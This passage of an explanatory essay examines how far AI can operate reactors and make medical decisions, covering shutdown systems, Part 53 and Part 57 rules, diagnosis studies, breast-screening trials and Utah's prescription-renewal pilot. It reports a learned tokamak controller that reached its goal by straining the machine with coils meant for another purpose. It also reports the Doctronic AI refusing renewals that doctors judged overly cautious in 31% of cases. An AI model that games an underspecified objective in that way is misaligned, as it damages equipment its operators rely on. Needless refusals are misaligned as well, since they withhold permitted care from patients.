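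Advice during an emergency is riskier because operators have less time to check it, but it might have helped at Three Mile Island. Within 20 minutes, the pressure had fallen while the pressuriser filled, the drain pipe was hot and an alarm had indicated water in the basement. Software that combined these signs might have alerted the crew, who were concentrating on one gauge, to a possible leak. The software would not have needed AI, because a simple comparison of the coolant's temperature and pressure would have shown that it was boiling.

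AI might have made the same mistake as the crew, who had never encountered that combination of events at the plant or in their training simulators. A system trained on those simulators would have had the same gap in its training. If it had also treated the valve's indicator light as proof that the valve was closed, it would have made the operators more confident in the wrong explanation.

In closed-loop control, the AI operates the equipment itself, and each action changes the readings it receives next. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces research on neural-network control of nuclear plants back to at least the 1990s. It cites several recent studies that used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. These systems followed changes in power or other conditions more closely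 than conventional controllers with fixed settings. The comparison was fairly easy, because a conventional controller that adjusts its settings would probably also have outperformed the fixed ones.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to supervise a simulated salt-cooled reactor. A "digital twin" is a computer model that is kept accurate with measurements from the plant. The paper also describes earlier work by Bae and colleagues, who trained software to switch coolant pumps and steam generators on and off while a plant starts up. Results like these show that a learned controller can handle the modelled plant, but a real plant also has worn valves, faulty sensors and badly written maintenance records.

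A learned controller can succeed at its task in an unacceptable way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes one trained to hold hot plasma in place with magnetic coils in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine. The controller strained the machine by using coils intended for another purpose. The engineers knew the proper use of those coils but had not written it into the task. After they removed the coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, it controlled the plasma successfully. With a fission reactor, engineers would have to find every such omission before the controller operated the plant.

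### Why AI is a poor fit for the shutdown system

Four copies of an AI system would make the same mistakes, as copies of any software do, so all four channels could cast the same wrong vote. Training four different networks would help less than one might expect if they all learned from the same simulator.

An AI system would also be hard to test. Showing that it matches the one failure in 250,000 emergencies calculated above would take about 750,000 realistic test emergencies without a failure, under the rule of three. A simulator could produce that many, but real accidents are too rare to show whether the simulator represents them accurately. The existing system only has to compare a reading with a limit, and technicians can test that directly. AI would therefore add considerable uncertainty to a job that simple equipment already does well.

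The case is stronger for letting AI run the plant within limits that it cannot change. A separate protection system could shut the reactor down if the AI made a serious mistake. American rules for the newest plants already take a similar approach to load following, in which a reactor adjusts its output to demand. An operator, an automated control system or a protection system with stricter limits must be able to block a change that could endanger the plant. These rules do not mention AI. An AI controller that often pushed the reactor to its limits would still cause many shutdowns.

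### Reactors with nobody on site

The NRC has traditionally required a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a reactor is running. Its new licensing framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC nuclear reactor licensing rule* (2026). The law firm Perkins Coie's *NRC finalizes new risk informed technology inclusive regulatory framework* explains that plants that can deal with accidents without human action can now use operators with a general licence instead of individual ones. These plants still need enough operators to monitor the reactors continually, and nobody else may work the controls.

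A second set of rules, Part 57, would go further for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation in their designs. Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. The conditions for operating reactors this way are less clear. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, and *Part 57*, by the Breakthrough Institute, an energy policy research group, listed the assumptions behind both among the points that would decide whether the rule worked.

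Several microreactor developers say they plan to apply under Part 57, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*. Identical reactors suit their business because a small reactor earns too little to pay for the round-the-clock staff that a large one has.

If the link fails, a remotely operated reactor can shut down and stay where it is, whereas a remotely piloted aircraft has to keep flying, avoid traffic and land. Signal delay also hardly matters if the reactor can stay safe for half an hour without an operator. But an immediate shutdown could be a bad choice for a reactor supplying a remote town in winter, so its designers might include a timer like the one on a drone to keep a short loss of signal from cutting off the power.

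The reactor must still lose its decay heat. By the earlier formula, a reactor that had produced 10 megawatts of heat for a year would still produce about 110 kilowatts one hour after shutdown and 50 kilowatts one day after. That is about 1/300 of the heat from each reactor at Daini, and a suitable design could let it escape into the surrounding air or ground without pumps. But a flood or a blocked air duct could interfere with the cooling, and nobody would be there to clear it. Remote operation is much easier to justify for a reactor that would never need a repair crew like Daini's.

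One operator overseeing a fleet of reactors would also face the same problem as a ground pilot overseeing ten airliners. An earthquake could affect several reactors and their communication links at once, just when the operator was most needed. If every reactor could shut down and cool itself, the operator's main job would be to find out what had happened and send help.

Part 57 would limit the radiation dose from an accident to 1 rem, which Canary Media compares to a CT scan. Even the most exposed person at the site boundary during the Three Mile Island accident would have received less than a tenth of that. So an accident could destroy a reactor and still meet the dose limit if the containment held. The limit is a sensible way to protect the public, but approval for remote operation would not guarantee that the reactor itself would survive an accident.

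### The nuclear timetable

As of December 2026, reactors shut down and start emergency cooling automatically. Part 53 permits automated load following and a smaller role for operators at plants that can manage accidents without operator action, but operators must still monitor those plants.

Most of the announced dates concern paperwork. Comments on Part 57 were due by 15 June 2026, according to *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The NRC projects that licensing and deployment under Part 57 could take 6 to 12 months, but that is a target for each application, not a date for the first remote reactor. Britain's nuclear regulator plans to review its guidance on the 30-minute rule in November 2029.

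Earlier attempts to speed up nuclear licensing give reason for caution. The process the NRC introduced in 1989 has so far led to only two reactors in commercial operation. Before the public comment period on Part 57, Canary Media expected a final rule within a few months. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the president's 2025 order to speed up licensing. This implies that Part 57, which belongs to the same effort, was not yet final. Neural-network control has also advanced slowly, and researchers are still testing it on simulated reactors some three decades after the early studies.

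The slowest remaining step is probably proving that a reactor can cool itself after any plausible accident with nobody nearby. The October rule may help because it lets companies use test results from government demonstration reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. Those tests can show whether the cooling works as designed, but a few demonstration reactors probably won't encounter the floods, blocked ducts and maintenance mistakes that a large fleet eventually would.

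## Medicine: diagnosis, prescribing and treatment by AI

Reactor accidents are too rare to show whether operators or machines handle them better. Doctors make similar decisions thousands of times a day and often learn later which ones were right, so researchers can compare a machine alone, a doctor alone and a doctor using the machine.

### Formulas against clinical judgement

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies of two ways of predicting outcomes such as a patient's recovery. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call them clinical and mechanical. In the clinical method, a person weighs the information informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the information. Meehl found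 that the mechanical method usually did at least as well as the clinical one.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, where mechanical prediction is preferable because it costs almost nothing to use.

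An equation always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a tired doctor may not. But the equation uses only the facts that someone enters. In Meehl's famous example, a formula correctly predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema, until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Experts tend to lose accuracy because they think they have found such an exception far more often than one occurs.

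### When a doctor makes the AI worse

In hospitals, AI usually advises a doctor, who makes the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, to test whether such pairs do better than either member alone. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. So AI usually helps the person, but giving the whole job to whichever does it better would usually help more.

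The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. Adding AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, while adding a person worsened the AI's results by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising bird species, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI is wrong.

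MIT Sloan notes that human-AI pairs did better at creating content than at making decisions, which is discouraging for medicine because diagnosing and prescribing are decisions. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the strongest language models, and in most of them the AI made a suggestion and the person decided. They are weaker evidence about arrangements that give the person and the AI different parts of the work.

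### Diagnosis on paper

AI's most impressive medical results come from tests on written cases. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 doctors on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors working alone included the correct diagnosis in their top ten suggestions 34% of the time, compared with 44% when they could search the web and 52% when they used a language model from Google. The model alone scored 59%, again higher than doctors using it.

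*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system on a task more like real work. The system started with a short summary of each of 304 cases from the same journal, then had to ask questions and order tests, each with a price. It diagnosed about 80% correctly, or up to 85.5% when it could spend more. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20% on the cases they tried, but the researchers barred them from using books, search engines or colleagues, so the gap overstates the AI's advantage. The journal also picks cases for being unusual. The cases included no healthy people, so the test could not show whether the system would order needless scans for someone with a headache.

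A complete written case is also easier to diagnose than a patient in conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Language models given the full text named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not adopt a correct suggestion. Newer models would score higher on the written cases, but they also depend on what the patient mentions.

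Real hospital records are a harder test. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested an OpenAI model on the notes of nearly 80 emergency patients in Boston. Using only the information available when each patient arrived, the model gave a correct or very close diagnosis in about two thirds of cases, compared with roughly half for two senior doctors. However, the model was tested afterwards, when no patient's treatment depended on its diagnosis.

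### AI in clinics and breast screening

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians working with and without a language model across 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The software checked clinicians' notes in the background and interrupted only if it found a serious problem. OpenAI, which made the model, helped run the study. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the software. Patients' recovery did not clearly improve. Of the patients whose clinicians had the software, 3.8% said they were no better afterwards, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

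The best evidence on patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the normal method. The AI scored each mammogram's risk of cancer from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but never cleared one by itself.

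Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, as ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports. The final results, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add what happened in the two years after screening:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
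|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they include those that radiologists missed and those that grow fastest. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that AI was not worse by more than the preset margin of 20%, but it did not show that AI was better, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be luck. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. Its claim about aggressive cancers rests on 43 cases against 59, a gap that chance would produce about one time in nine.

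The 76 extra cancers found at screening are a real increase, but the benefit of finding them is uncertain. If all of them had been about to cause symptoms, about 76 fewer cancers should have appeared over the following two years, but only 11 fewer did. Most of the extra cancers were probably slower-growing. Finding those early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some that would never have done harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these outcomes. The saving in radiologists' time is much clearer, and is enough to justify the method if cancers between screenings do not increase.

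### When the radiologist and the AI disagreed

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) recorded what happened when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Their German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women, and radiologists used AI for 260,739 of them. The software labelled many scans as normal before radiologists read them, and it alerted radiologists if they marked a scan as clear that it had rated highly suspicious.

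| Who suspected cancer | Scans | Women recalled for tests | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 3,959 | 541 | 204 |
| Only a radiologist | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |

These counts show how often the AI was right when it and radiologists disagreed, without the disagreement formula's assumption that errors are independent. The AI was right about the 204 cancers that it alone suspected, and about the 8,012 scans that only a radiologist found suspicious and that led to no cancer diagnosis. Together these are 8,216 of the 11,991 disagreements, or 69%. Radiologists dismissed most of the AI's alerts, usually without further tests, so any undiagnosed cancers among those women would raise the AI's share.

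The 69% figure doesn't show how differently the two kinds of disagreement turned out. Doctors found one cancer for every 2.7 women recalled when only the AI was suspicious, but one for every 95 when only a radiologist was. Letting the AI clear the scans it judged normal on its own would have spared 1,905 women a recall and missed 20 cancers. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, and many people would say it is more than 95 times worse.

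### Systems that already act alone

Some medical systems already make decisions without a doctor's approval, within narrow limits:

| System | What it decides | Main limits | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening for diabetics | Whether to refer the patient | One disease, adults with no earlier diagnosis of it | The maker, if clinics follow its instructions |
| Automatic insulin delivery | How much insulin to give between meals | Patient enters meals, pump caps doses | Maker for defects, doctor for settings |
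| Utah prescription renewals | Whether to renew an existing prescription | About 190 drugs, no controlled substances | The company and a named doctor |
| Experimental surgical robots | How to move the instruments | Animal tissue only | No patients yet |

High blood sugar can damage the retina and cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects this damage and was the first AI to diagnose a disease without a doctor reading the images. Clinic staff photograph the eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of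 the others. About 24% had more than mild disease. At that rate, among 1,000 patients the software would catch about 208 cases, miss 30 and refer 71 people unnecessarily.

The AI test missed 30 cases, but many diabetics never see an eye specialist. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people to an AI test during their diabetes appointment or a referral for an eye exam elsewhere. Everyone offered the AI test completed it, compared with 22% of those referred. At those rates, an AI test that catches 87% of cases would find far more disease than referral, even if the specialists missed nothing.

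People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all day, and too much can kill them within hours. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading every five minutes to a pump, and a controller predicts the coming level and adjusts the insulin. Most of these controllers follow written rules and are not AI. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared one with an ordinary pump and sensor in 168 patients. The controller kept glucose in the target range for about 2.6 more hours a day (11 percentage points) and also reduced dangerous lows.

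An automated insulin pump can make a dosing decision every five minutes, which no doctor could do and no patient could do while asleep. If the pump loses the sensor's signal, it returns to a stored schedule, much as a drone falls back on a stored plan when it loses its link. The weak point may be elsewhere in the system. In 2024 a fault in a phone app from the pump maker Tandem drained pump batteries, and the FDA's recall notice listed 224 injuries.

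Autonomous surgery is at a much earlier stage. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learned part of a gallbladder removal from recordings of surgeons. It had to find, clip and cut the duct and artery in 17 steps. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders without help, though more slowly than a surgeon. Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. The organs also came from dead animals, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing. In 2022, an earlier robot stitched the intestines of live pigs, with a person choosing among its plans.

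### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a broader transfer of authority. Since January 2026, residents have been able to pay Doctronic, an AI service, $4 to renew a prescription. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how the chatbot asks about the patient's health and checks a national pharmacy database for the original prescription. It can then renew the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

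Before Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions alone, doctors must check its work in each group of drugs. They check the first 250 renewals in a group before these reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone except for cases it refers to a doctor. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), it completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received up to September. At most two groups of drugs could therefore have passed the first stage by then, so the figures provide almost no evidence of how the AI performs alone.

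Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the company's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the other 9% and sided with the AI on about two thirds of them, which left 3% of the recommendations supported by neither doctor. This is a weak test of who was right, because both doctors worked for the company and the first had usually asked for more information instead of refusing.

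When the AI declined to renew a prescription, doctors thought it overly cautious 31% of the time, and a co-founder said the company could tune it to approve more. That would make the service more useful but reduce its margin for error. A needless referral briefly delays the patient, while a wrong renewal could cause bleeding or a dangerous heart rhythm.

Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even if none of the 600 renewals had led to serious harm, that would rule out only rates of serious harm above about one in 200, and doctors had checked most or all of the renewals first. Reviewers raised safety concerns about 13 renewals in which both doctors disagreed with the AI. In spring 2026, the state did not have "robust evidence" of either benefit or harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious incidents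 and left most measures of benefit for later.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. Alan Smith, its chair, told Perrone that patients' conditions had often changed when they came back after six months, and that the list included blood thinners. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that the pilot already included many safeguards and promised to involve the board more. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, one of them for irregular heartbeats.

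The more serious objection is that the AI may not have access to blood tests or doctors' notes. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic cites, found no public sign that it does. Some drugs on the list, including a common thyroid medicine, need regular blood tests. An abnormal result is a broken leg in Meehl's sense, and good rules for referring difficult cases can't help if the software never receives the result. Giving the AI access to test results would probably improve safety more than having a doctor reread the same conversation.

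Responsibility is less clear in practice than in Utah's official documents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, that companies must carry insurance or self-insure, and that patients keep all their legal remedies. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. But the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers reported that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required private arbitration. Utah says its agreements forbid broad disclaimers, and state slides list changes to the terms, so the company may have fixed part of this.

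The named doctor is a weak safeguard once the AI works alone, because they can take responsibility for the rules it follows but can't catch a mistake in a prescription renewal they never see. The company controls the software and profits from it, so it should bear most of the liability for the software's errors.

### Unfamiliar patients and wrong advice

An AI that works well in one hospital may fail in another. Many American hospitals used software from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The software missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Hospitals can guard against this by testing software on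 their own past patients' records before using it, and by repeating the test as patients and equipment change.

Doctors often accept wrong advice from AI, which limits the benefit of keeping them in charge. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly. Hospitals could hide the suggestion until the radiologist has recorded a judgement, as some pilots proposed for the airport tool.

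Fear of lawsuits may push doctors the same way. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked Americans acting as jurors to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When AI had detected the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Doctors worried about such verdicts will follow the AI's warnings even when they have good reason to reject them. Courts could reduce this pressure by considering how often the AI's warnings are false.

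### Losing the skill to check

The clearest warning about loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths that may become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight these growths. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

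The drop is too large to be likely by chance, but lost skill may not be the whole cause. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to AI, so the later patients examined without it may have differed from the earlier ones. The doctors also became busier, with total examinations rising from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, they found growths in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it at the start. If the AI helped at all, something besides dependence on it must have lowered the rate, such as a heavier workload or healthier patients.

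Still, the result fits Bainbridge's prediction about operators whose skills fade. If the AI is always available and more accurate than the doctor, the loss of skill may be acceptable, just as few people mind that doctors rely on scanners. The loss becomes dangerous if the hospital counts on the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. Doctors could do some examinations without AI to stay in practice and to let hospitals measure any decline.

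### What patients say they want

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 Americans in December 2022, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. But 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, while 59% would not want an AI-driven robot to operate on them. People seem to object less when a mistake is easier to put right. The survey predates most people's experience of chatbots, so opinions may have changed. Opinions also depend on the alternative, because a patient who prefers a doctor to AI may still prefer AI to a three-month wait. Doctronic says many Utah patients return for a second or third prescription, which shows that some find the service convenient but not that it is safe.

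### The medical timetable

As of December 2026, AI can screen diabetics' eyes in the United States without a doctor reading the images. In Europe, Oxipit's software has been allowed since 2022 to report some normal chest X-rays by itself. Insulin pumps adjust doses around the clock. Utah allows AI to renew prescriptions under staged checks and has begun to let it issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a service from Nolla Health that prescribes creams for mild acne. A doctor must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then review those for the next 500 after the AI issues them. It is unclear whether these services also need federal approval. The FDA had not authorised any medical chatbot by July.

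The Nolla pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Utah can extend each 12-month agreement twice, so Doctronic's agreement, which the state dates from October 2025, could last until October 2028 at the latest. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the newest pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. Doctronic plans to expand to other states but has given no dates. *The Guardian* reported in July 2025 that surgical robots like the Johns Hopkins one could begin human trials within a decade.

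Earlier forecasts were better about what AI would be able to do than about when medicine would use it:

| Forecast | Year made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's Watson would guide cancer treatment at MD Anderson, a Texas hospital | 2013 | The hospital shelved the project after spending $62 million |
| AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten (Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher) | 2016 | AI matches them at some tasks, but hospitals still employ them to read most scans |
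| Doctronic would soon move to fully automatic renewals | 2026 | Fewer than 600 completed renewals by the end of September |

Even approved systems spread slowly. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye screening by mid-2023, five years after the FDA authorised it.

The slowest remaining step is following enough patients to find out how often AI harms them when no doctor checks its decisions. To show with 95% confidence that serious harm occurs in fewer than one prescription renewal in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 renewals with no serious harm. At the pace of the first nine months, that would take nearly 40 years. Including more states and patients could shorten the wait considerably, but only if someone checks on those patients months later. The companies' monthly reports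 cover only the harm they hear about.
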